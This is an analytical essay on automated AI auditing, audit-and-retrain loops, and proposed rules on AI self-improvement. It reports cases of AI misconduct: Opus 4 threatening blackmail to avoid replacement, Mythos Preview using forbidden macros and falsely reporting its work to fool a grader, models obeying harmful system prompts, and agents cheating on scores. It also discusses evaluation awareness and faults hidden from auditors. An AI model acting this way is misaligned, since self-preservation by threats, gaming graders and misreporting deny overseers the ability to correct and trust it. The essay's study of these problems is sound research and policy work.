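Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models by conversation alone. A person writes a short "seed instruction" that describes a situation to explore. An auditor model plays the user and invents the tools and documents that the situation requires. Anthropic says the auditor adjusts when the model being tested does something unexpected. A judge model scores the conversations and picks out the most interesting ones for people to read.

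Anthropic's *Petri* reports a first trial on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. The tool drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing, and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the models.

Petri's poor result in AuditBench comes partly from the choice of seed instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on each model with 106 of its standard seed instructions, many of them about high-stakes sabotage, and gave the auditor summaries of the 50 most worrying or bizarre conversations. With the summaries, the auditor identified models that agree with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it identified models that secretly put animal welfare first in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. The auditor also asked the model far fewer questions when it had the summaries, and many of those questions were about self-preservation, a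 subject it hardly ever raised otherwise.

### Audits before release

Petri has been part of Anthropic's checks on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* says that Petri was also used in a collaboration with OpenAI.

Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, which report a developer's tests of a new model. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises the method used for Claude Mythos Preview. An investigator model held 2,300 sessions with the target model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a judge scored the target on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. The investigator could write the target's instructions, fake its tool results, write replies on its behalf, and rewind a conversation to try something else.

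The scores let Anthropic compare one model with the next. It called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, and later reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour. The card for Sonnet 5 has a section for Claude's review of the assessment.

Some evidence suggests that this process would catch a dangerous model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and five models are a small sample.

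A model may also behave well because it has recognised the audit. For its newest models, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript. A judge then scores how strongly the model's internal activity links awareness of a test to something the model then did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 32% for Opus 5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of whether the awareness made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much. Here, at least, access to internals gives auditors evidence that conversation alone might miss, since a model may not mention that it suspects a test.

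### What an audit produces

An audit can produce a description of a fault, prompts that trigger it, and an account of its cause, as one investigation of Claude Opus 4.6 did. An automated audit showed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the answer to a sum was 491, but researchers had rigged the calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for the cause with a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this.

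A description of a fault can help someone build a more capable model, depending on the fault. Removing a preference for Russia would not make a model better at any task, but stopping it from inventing citations would make it a better research assistant. Correcting the AuditBench models that write flawed reward functions would make them better at AI research, the skill most relevant to a ban on self-improvement.

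Developers can use prompts that trigger a fault to check whether a repair has worked, and can also turn them into training examples. The evaluation agent is more general because it can build a test from a written description. Its published tests concern alignment, but an engineer could describe a weakness in arithmetic instead, and good tests are much of what engineers need to choose between versions of a model.

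The cause of a model's error is probably the most valuable finding for capabilities, because it can also apply to the next model. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered 48 to a maths problem even though its working repeatedly came to 24. Researchers suspected that it had memorised wrong answers to maths problems in its training data, and investigated with a natural language autoencoder. If a company finds and corrects such answers, every later model trained on that data has a better chance of learning the right ones.

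In another case, from a transcript of its training, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one anyway and labelled its work as free of them. The explanations indicated that it meant to mislead whatever was grading the task. A safety team should know about such a worrying fault. Engineers also learn from it that the grader is easy to fool, and a model trained with a better grader has to learn the task.

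A regulator might therefore exempt audits that report faults and the prompts that trigger them, and restrict audits that look for causes. Restricting the second kind would remove much of the audits' value for safety. In the case of the rigged calculator, the explanations mentioned deception only when Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. Without looking for a cause, they could not have distinguished noticing a conflict from planning to deceive, and the two call for different responses.

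### The same agent can debug a training run

Auditing agents consist mostly of general-purpose software. Sheshadri and colleagues built theirs with a general kit for making agents, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs on Claude Code, which programmers use for ordinary software. The rest of each agent is a set of instructions and a few tools for questioning a model, reading its activity and searching its data.

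An auditing agent could help an engineer find out why a model got worse at maths during a week of training. It could ask the model maths questions, read its internal activity where it goes wrong, search that week's data and test its best guess. The investigator took the same steps with Haiku, and a search that can find invented documents about reward models can also find maths problems with wrong answers. None of these studies measured how well an auditing agent debugs a training run, but people have already used an auditing tool for ordinary debugging, tracing Claude's unwanted Russian to faulty training data.

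Anthropic also keeps the two kinds of work close together. Its alignment assessment of Mythos Preview included the automated audit, Anthropic's monitoring of the model during training, and a review of the model's training data. Treutlein and colleagues note that the company already uses Claude models to help develop future ones. Anthropic has also had Claude train other models to do better on alignment benchmarks, so one AI system can have the skills to both find a fault and correct it.

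An exemption for auditing would therefore permit the task without limiting what else the auditing model could be used for. An exempt auditor would need a version of a powerful model with Ban RSI's proposed safeguards relaxed. The safeguards would then have to distinguish safety questions from engineering ones, even though a question such as "Why does this model give wrong answers?" could be either.

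Limiting the auditor's access would be easier to enforce. An agent that could only converse with the model would have done almost as well in AuditBench as one with more access, and it could not search the training data on an engineer's behalf. But it would find fewer causes of the model's behaviour, and a model that recognises a test could mislead it more easily.

A developer could also rely on weaker auditors. The agents described here use models that Ban RSI would still allow in research, so they could keep working without an exemption. But companies would keep building stronger models while the auditors stayed the same. Haiku 4.5 already found the hidden behaviour in only about a fifth of runs on the hardest AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues made from an open model released in 2024.

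Alternatively, an outside organisation could run a powerful auditor on its own computers. Petri is free to download and needs only to exchange messages with the target model, so the developer would not have to hand over the model's weights or give its engineers access to the auditor. The engineers would still receive the audit report.

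## Retraining a model on what an AI audit found

Engineers who receive an audit report usually want to fix the problems it describes. They change the model's training data or rewards, retrain it, and repeat the audit. In this audit-and-retrain loop, an AI's findings about one version of a model change the next version. Anthropic has documented several such cycles since 2025, and AI systems did more of the work in the later ones.

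### Claude Opus 4 and a forgotten dataset

Claude 4, from 2025, was the first family of models that Anthropic audited during training. People wrote 207 instructions for an auditing agent, which used them to hold conversations with successive versions of the model. The transcripts were Anthropic's biggest single source of information about how Claude Opus 4 behaved.

The most worrying fault was that early versions obeyed harmful system prompts, the instructions that a company building on the model sets before a user writes anything. One version, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. While looking for the cause, Anthropic's staff found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They did not think this was the whole cause, and they changed the alignment training in several ways.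 In one test, the system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early versions almost always complied with prompts like this, but the final version complied about as rarely as older Claude models did.

People made the decisions in this cycle, and the auditor contributed very little to the training. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) says that the company used the auditing tools to make a few dozen reinforcement learning prompts, which had no appreciable effect even on the behaviours they targeted. The audits mattered more because they influenced how much harmlessness training the model received and how strongly that training emphasised system prompts.

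Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against deploying an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version and relied partly on its own automated audit to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

### Fixing the blackmail

The same assessment included a test in which an engineer was about to replace Opus 4 and was also having an affair. In one version, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for a repair. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of data and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime:

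| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude wrote much of this data. For the last set, it drafted the users' questions, reviewed them, and rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%. People proposed the explanations for the fault and chose which data to try.

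Training on dilemmas similar to the tests made blackmail rarer in those tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated audit. A company that repeated only the original test would therefore have thought it had solved the problem. Anthropic had used such data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

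### Persona vectors

Audit reports often name a trait, such as sycophancy. Developers can act on that finding during training by using persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activity that represents a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait, which an auditing agent's report could supply.

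One use is to screen training data. The developer compares the model's activity on a training answer with its activity on the answer it would have written itself:

push = (activity on the training answer − activity on the model's own answer) · v

where v is the persona vector, scaled to length one. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the training answer produces (3, 2) and the model's own answer produces (1, 1). The difference is (2, 1), so the push is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A large positive number is a warning that training on this answer would move the model towards the trait.

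The developer can also keep the data and use preventative steering, which adds the vector to the model's activity during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the steering already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward it.

Early tests suggested that this leaves general ability intact, but they did not check the model's refusals. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, with the steering at different strengths. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points, but refusals changed much more. In a Qwen model with seven billion weights, the strongest steering against hallucination cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 72.3% to 4.4%. The hallucination data had weakened the model's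 refusals, so the steering may mostly have undone that damage.

The side effect can also go in the opposite direction. In a Llama model, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9% on the same benchmark, while results on another safety benchmark improved slightly. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small changes may be noise. The large changes still show that a repair can affect other behavior even when the model's general-knowledge score stays steady.

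### When an AI runs the cycle

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that does most of the work after the audit. The agent starts with one example of bad behaviour found by auditing tools and hypothesises what else might trigger it. It then generates harmful requests and harmless counterparts, fine-tunes the model on a mixture of these and ordinary data, and tests the result. People chose the faults to fix and set the targets, which were a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks.

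A3 reduced a small Qwen model's sycophancy on an outside benchmark from 68% to 42%, with little change on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. A Llama model was harder to fix. When Zhang and colleagues trained it with a simpler method and the settings that suited Qwen, one of its capability scores fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by training on 85% ordinary data, but then it reduced sycophancy only slightly.

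Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the cycle on a much more powerful model in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, as part of the project in which agents outperformed 28 human researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet was slightly weaker than the early Opus, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general capability. Sonnet was allowed to write training data but not to invent training methods.

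After each attempt, the auditing tool Petri tested Opus for ten faults. The system rejected any attempt that made a fault significantly worse, made Opus refuse harmless requests more often, or made it more aware of being tested. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of the gap.

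Anthropic calls Sonnet's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. That comparison is generous to Sonnet because Sonnet worked directly to improve the Petri score, its result is the best of more than 50 attempts, and Anthropic's own training has to deal with more than these ten faults. The researchers also did not test whether the repair would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that a method Claude found for an earlier alignment problem brought no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

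Even so, in two and a half days one AI produced most of a measured improvement in another, slightly stronger AI. Anthropic suggests it might one day want Claude to "directly align its stronger successors".

### Whether this is AI improving AI

The Opus experiment fits the plain meaning of "AI improving AI". Sonnet's work made Opus a better model. The ten faults included hallucination, hiding uncertainty and reward hacking, and a model with fewer of these faults is more useful as well as safer.

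The retrained model may also be a better AI researcher. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents tried. In most cases, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. If a developer trained this habit out of the next model, that model would do the next round of repairs more honestly and waste fewer experiments. And if alignment training is delaying a release, finishing it in 60 hours means the next generation of models arrives sooner.

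On the other side, people chose the ten faults, checked the benchmarks by hand and decided what would count as success. They wanted better behaviour, and the evidence suggests that general ability did not rise. On the small open models in the main experiments, the best methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These methods still passed the capability check because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The study is therefore weak evidence that the methods preserved capability, and even weaker evidence that they increased it.

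The argument from human choice also weakens as people hand more of the work to AI. *Alignment is not solved* reports that during 2025 Claude took over almost all of the research coding and most of the transcript reading. People who choose a repair based on that work are relying on evidence that an AI collected and sorted.

Reliability makes the distinction between behaviour and capability harder to keep. Take an invented example. An agent works on tasks of 70 steps, and in 1% of steps it ignores the result of a tool and reports its own guess. An auditor describes this as dishonesty. If one such error ruins the task, the chance of success is

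(1 − failure rate per step)^(number of steps) = 0.99^70 ≈ 49%

Retraining halves the failure rate to 0.5%, which raises the chance of success to 0.995^70, or about 70%. The longest task that the agent completes at least half the time grows from 68 steps to 138. The agent can now finish work, including AI research, that its developer could not have trusted it with before, even though nobody has taught it a new skill.

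The example assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never catches them. An agent that checks its own work would gain less. But fixing any fault that interrupts long tasks would still help, and developers have strong commercial reasons to fix such faults first.

### Faults that the auditor cannot see

The loop of auditing and retraining could also make models worse in a way that no audit reveals. Retraining can remove a fault or only hide it from the auditor, and both look like success. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a released model may show no visible trace of behaviour that evaluators could have detected partway through training. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) compares the process to natural selection, since models that fail their tests do not get to "reproduce". This selection favours models that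 pass, whether or not they are safe.

How bad this gets depends on how the developer uses the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical developer whose training ideas produce an aligned model 10% of the time, and who has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

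Now suppose the developer trains each model to pass the test. If a small change lets a misaligned model pass while staying misaligned, the misaligned models will learn that change, and the chance will stay at about 10%. Goodfire's critics feared the same outcome when a probe supplies the reward.

The post concludes that such a test should be used to accept or reject models and never to train them. Its numbers depend on training ideas succeeding or failing independently. One commenter objected that in reality either many of the ideas will work or almost none will. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training already includes many imperfect measures of alignment, so a developer has to decide which to train on and which to hold back. Sonnet's repair of Opus falls between selecting models with a test and training on it, because no training step followed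 the audit score directly, but the score determined which of about 50 attempts won.

Repeating repairs until the audit is clean raises the risk of leaving a hidden fault. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 50% chance of removing a fault, a 10% chance of hiding it and a 40% chance of leaving it visible to the audit. If the developer keeps trying until the audit no longer finds the fault, there is a one in six chance that it has been hidden rather than removed. After ten different faults, the chance that at least one is still there is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%, even though the latest audit found nothing.

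Hidden faults could also spread to later models through training data written by AI systems. For the advice data, Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the larger Opus 4, because Opus was more prone to the fault they wanted to fix. They could avoid Opus only because they knew about its fault.

*Notes on Claude 4 system card* observes, from experience of conventional audits, that when an audit finds many issues, nobody has time to look for the subtle ones. Fixing the obvious problems first might let a second or third cycle find them, provided that the auditor changes its tests. Anthropic partly did this with Claude 4. After training on a few of the auditor's prompts, it added new instructions that approached the same behaviours from other angles.

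### Three places to cut the loop

A regulator could interrupt the cycle at the report, at the human decision or at the training run.

If the developer's engineers learned only whether the model had passed the audit, they could not easily train it against the findings, which would protect the test. But the problem with Opus 4's system prompts would then have been much harder to trace to a missing dataset. Withholding the findings also works only if the number of audits is limited. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents saw only scores, never test questions, and still improved the models on all ten faults.

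Requiring a person to approve each change would disrupt safety work least, because it is close to what Anthropic did in 2025. But it would do little to slow capabilities, since a person would readily approve a repair that also lets an agent finish longer tasks. Approval also becomes a weaker check as the number of proposals grows. The agents produced more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper explaining its method before training began. Human control probably matters more earlier, in choosing which faults to repair and how to measure success, and people still made those choices in every cycle described here.

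A rule could forbid an AI to write the data for a training run or start the run. This would stop Sonnet's repair of Opus but allow most of the work on Claude 4. It is the most direct way to prevent one AI from improving another, but it would slow repairs, and a dangerous fault might stay in the model for longer. Developers could mitigate some faults in the meantime by changing the system prompt. Anthropic largely did this in June 2026 for Mythos 5's problems in some areas of child safety, while it worked on correcting them when training future models.

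The rule would be hard to enforce. In the main experiments, each training run took about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best dataset for Opus had only about 2,400 examples, which an engineer could add to an ordinary training run without an inspector noticing. A regulator would need records of who or what wrote the data.

Restricting the training run is therefore the strongest way to slow self-improvement, though withholding the audit report is better for catching hidden faults. A developer could train on one auditor's findings and use a second auditor only to decide on release, much as Goodfire suggests for interpretability tools. It would then not have to withhold every report. But the two auditors may share blind spots if a company builds both from its own models. In the Petri audits of the small open models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both questioned the models and judged their answers.

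## Anthropic's 14-day rule and the US bills on self-improving AI

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule on using AI to improve AI. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed a federal law for frontier AI, the most capable models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and listed the rule among the steps Anthropic would take without such a law.

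The word "aimed" makes this a purpose test. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), safety and security work can still use the new model during the 14 days.

Under Amodei's proposal for Congress, a much more capable model could not "be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" for an initial 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. "Enhance" describes a result, so this wording is closer to an effect test than Anthropic's own rule is. If a safety project happened to discover a cheaper way to train models, Anthropic's rule would allow the project because of its aim, but the proposed law might not.

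### Labels and repairs in the first 14 days

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on Monday and has it label its own neurons on Tuesday. The rule allows this if the purpose is to find signs of deception. It probably forbids it if the purpose is to find neurons that the next model could do without, although a company could argue that making a model cheaper to run doesn't make it more capable. The labels might be identical in both cases, and a general catalogue of neurons may have no specific purpose when the work starts.

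The rule's wording restricts what the new model does but doesn't cover what people do with the results. An engineer could read the new model's labels a day after it produces them and use them to design the next model. An older model could help, since the wait applies only to the newest one.

An audit-and-retrain loop would also be allowed if its aim was to correct misbehaviour, but the same training data would be forbidden if the stated aim was to help agents finish longer tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 needed about 60 hours to repair ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. At that pace, a new model could finish five such projects one after another within the 14 days. It is unclear whether "future AI models" includes a later version of the model that Anthropic has just trained. If it does not, Anthropic could have the new model improve itself for any reason.

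Other terms are just as unclear. The 14 days start "after training", but Anthropic can use unfinished versions of a model before then, and training often continues after a model first becomes useful. The quoted wording does not specify who decides whether a model advances the frontier, whether "research" includes routine engineering, or how to treat a project with two aims.

No one can infer a project's aim from the people working on it, either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of Anthropic's capability staff now work on safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following, including several of the most senior leads. This should help safety work, but it also means people who know how to build better models will be studying the newest one.

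Still, a purpose test is easier to apply from inside a company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let the evaluation organisation METR assess its models and safety practices. Amodei wants the law to give such evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Evaluators could then read a project's plans, ask its staff what they were trying to do, and check whether the answers matched the work.

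### Whether two weeks is worth having

Häggström considers the rule almost worthless. If AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, the rule would delay this by 6 × 14 = 84 days, assuming all progress stops during each wait. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. On this view, a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

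Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay, asked for development to slow enough for work on the risks to keep up. He thinks even a short wait is useful because it prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

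A fixed wait also becomes more restrictive as development gets faster. Suppose each generation of models takes T days to build, and that work cannot start until the wait for the previous generation is over:

increase in time per generation = wait / T

If a generation takes 180 days, a 14-day wait adds about 8%. If AI shortens that to 30 days, the same wait adds 47%, and a 75-day wait would add 250%. A rule that causes little delay now could slow a runaway process considerably. But these figures overstate the delay, because people and older models can keep working during the wait.

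*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a fuller model of AI progress, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a rapid takeoff, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland stresses that all these figures are highly uncertain.

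Lifland welcomes the rule as a step in the right direction and a chance to practise the technique, but wants a much longer slowdown and an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project also doubts that AI companies can learn to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even if AI speeds up the safety research. If so, 14 days of privileged access to a new model will not give safety researchers much of a lead.

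Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's broader strategy. Anthropic hopes to lead the industry in capability so that other companies copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz argues that this strategy also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. The purpose test is vulnerable to the same pressure, because a company that fears falling behind has a reason to describe borderline work as safety research.

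### What the two bills would reach

Two proposals in the US Congress would go much further than a waiting period. Sanders and Casar introduced one in September 2026 and summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

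The summary mentions neither interpretability nor an exemption for safety research. Labelling a model's neurons is probably legal if the explainer model is legal, since labelling does not create a new system. It is less clear whether work that involves training, such as building a natural language autoencoder, would be legal, because the summary does not define "advanced AI development".

Interpretability could also affect which models the ban covers. The first definition includes systems that "can easily be modified" to reach human-level abilities. Venhoff and colleagues raised a base model's maths scores by steering at most about a tenth of its tokens. If researchers found a similarly simple way to bring out much broader abilities, a legal model might become illegal without any change to its weights. Developers would then have a reason not to look for hidden capabilities, even though looking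 for them is one of the things safety evaluators most want developers to do.

The new agency would probably need interpretability itself, because it would have to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout development and supervise the removal of capabilities such as resisting shutdown. This amounts to auditing a model, then retraining or editing it. It is unclear from the summary whether a powerful AI could do any of this work.

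Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill aimed more directly at self-improvement. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, had not seen the bill and relies on CNBC's account of a summary Khanna had shared. According to that account, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that autonomously change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models.

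An AI that labels neurons does not improve itself, so Khanna's ban would probably not cover it. Sonnet's repair of Opus is harder to classify, because one model improved another but people had set the goals. The phrase "on their own" could exclude any process that a person starts, which would leave most of today's AI-led research outside the ban. The phrase could also be read to include long stretches of unsupervised work. Training licenses might matter more in practice, since a regulator could require approval for a repair even if the ban did not cover it.

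Khanna's criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment systems could also apply to some interpretability research. Researchers sometimes suppress a model's refusals to learn how refusal works, or steer a model to behave as if nobody is testing it. If "safeguards" includes learned behaviour such as refusal, these experiments could be crimes unless the law made an exception for test copies.

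*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), in the magazine *Reason*, reports that Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement in the next Congress. The ban's drafters would have to address research agents more directly, because a ban on self-improvement depends on what an AI is doing as well as how capable it is.

### Anthropic's filter on outside researchers

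Anthropic had already tried to separate forbidden from permitted AI research in other people's use of its models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with "frontier LLM development", giving as examples building pretraining pipelines, building distributed training infrastructure and designing AI chips. The company feared that other developers would use Fable to build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards.

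Under these limits, Anthropic planned to make the model's answers to AI research requests less effective without telling users which requests were affected. It would have done this by altering the prompt, adjusting some of the model's weights or adding steering vectors, a tool from interpretability research.

Interpretability was not among the examples, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) places mechanistic interpretability, along with safety training, close to the boundary of frontier development. Its author asked many friends in safety research, and almost none could tell whether their projects would trigger the limits, which made them very hesitant to use Fable. The post also notes that Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using its services to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any" AI models or algorithms. Read literally, this might cover even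 a sparse autoencoder.

Secrecy could make the filter harder to evade. People who try to get past a filter often change a request repeatedly until it succeeds, and they can see from a visible refusal that an attempt has failed. But secrecy also prevented honest users from reporting mistakes. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed the policy within days. It announced that flagged requests would visibly go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead (Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and it revised the system card to match.

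The visible version still made mistakes. It moved one commenter on the post about silent safeguards to Opus while they were checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine learning paper. Fable's other filters were also strict. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

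Mistakes like these are hard to avoid when the forbidden work is rare. Anthropic estimated that the original limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. Suppose 200 requests in a million concern frontier development and the filter catches 180 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.012% of the rest, or about 120 requests, then two in five flagged requests are mistakes. Interpretability researchers would probably be overrepresented among the users wrongly flagged, because they use the same code and vocabulary as engineers who train models.

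Under the 14-day rule and the filter, Anthropic's own interpretability researchers can use a new model from the first day because the company knows what they are working on. But an outside researcher doing the same work may get a weaker model for as long as the filter stays in place, because the company can judge an outsider's purpose only from the request. An exemption based on purpose would therefore favour safety research inside the large companies unless outsiders could prove what they were doing.

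### Measuring the effect on capability

A regulator could measure whether safety work raises capabilities instead of judging intentions. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a relevant method in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. They were concerned that a benchmark labelled "safety" may mostly measure how capable a model is.

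They first collected the scores of many language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then combined each model's scores into one number:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is the model's score on one test, adjusted so that all the tests have the same average and spread. The weights w come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This combination accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation, so a single number describes general capability fairly well.

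Finally, they compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark. Here is a made-up example with four models:

| Model | Capability rank | Truthfulness rank | Jailbreak resistance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |

For n models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

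The truthfulness ranks differ from the capability ranks by 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The squared differences for jailbreak resistance add up to 10, which gives 1 − 60/60 = 0. In this example, more capable models tend to be more truthful but are no better at resisting attempts to get around their safety training.

Many real safety benchmarks resemble the truthfulness column. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated strongly with general capability, as did scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Scores on tests of bias and jailbreak resistance generally did not correlate strongly with capability. More capable models scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should concentrate on goals separable from general capability, since ordinary development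 will improve the others anyway.

A regulator could use these correlations to decide which goals to exempt, readily exempting work on jailbreaks but looking more closely at work on truthfulness. But a correlation across models does not show how a particular project will affect a model's capabilities. Larger models may be more truthful because they know more, and making a model more truthful by other means may not teach it anything else. Goodfire's training against hallucination left Gemma's scores on standard benchmarks unchanged or slightly lower.

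The method would also have missed the most important case so far. Olsson and colleagues were not trying to raise a safety score, so there were no benchmark results to correlate with capability. The capability gain also appeared in another team's architecture, H3.

Later alignment studies, including those by Zhang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, test individual projects more directly by measuring a model's capabilities before and after a repair. They use these measurements to check whether the repair reduced the model's capabilities, but an effect test for an exemption would have to check whether it increased them.

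It would also have to detect small ones. If two versions of a model each get about half the answers right on n questions, random variation can easily produce a difference of up to about

2 × √(0.5 / n)

With 165 questions, the smallest drop that Chen and colleagues could detect was about 11 percentage points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 2,200 questions. In Qwen's experiment with steered bad answers, school maths scores rose 1.4 to 5.9 points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A test as coarse as Chen and colleagues' would have missed all of these gains. A regulator could demand larger tests, but a company could still gain a good deal from many small repairs that each stay within the limit.

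General benchmarks may also be the wrong measure for a ban on self-improvement, because a more reliable agent can do better research without scoring higher on them. The regulator would need to measure how well the repaired model does AI research.

### Counting the research that AI does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

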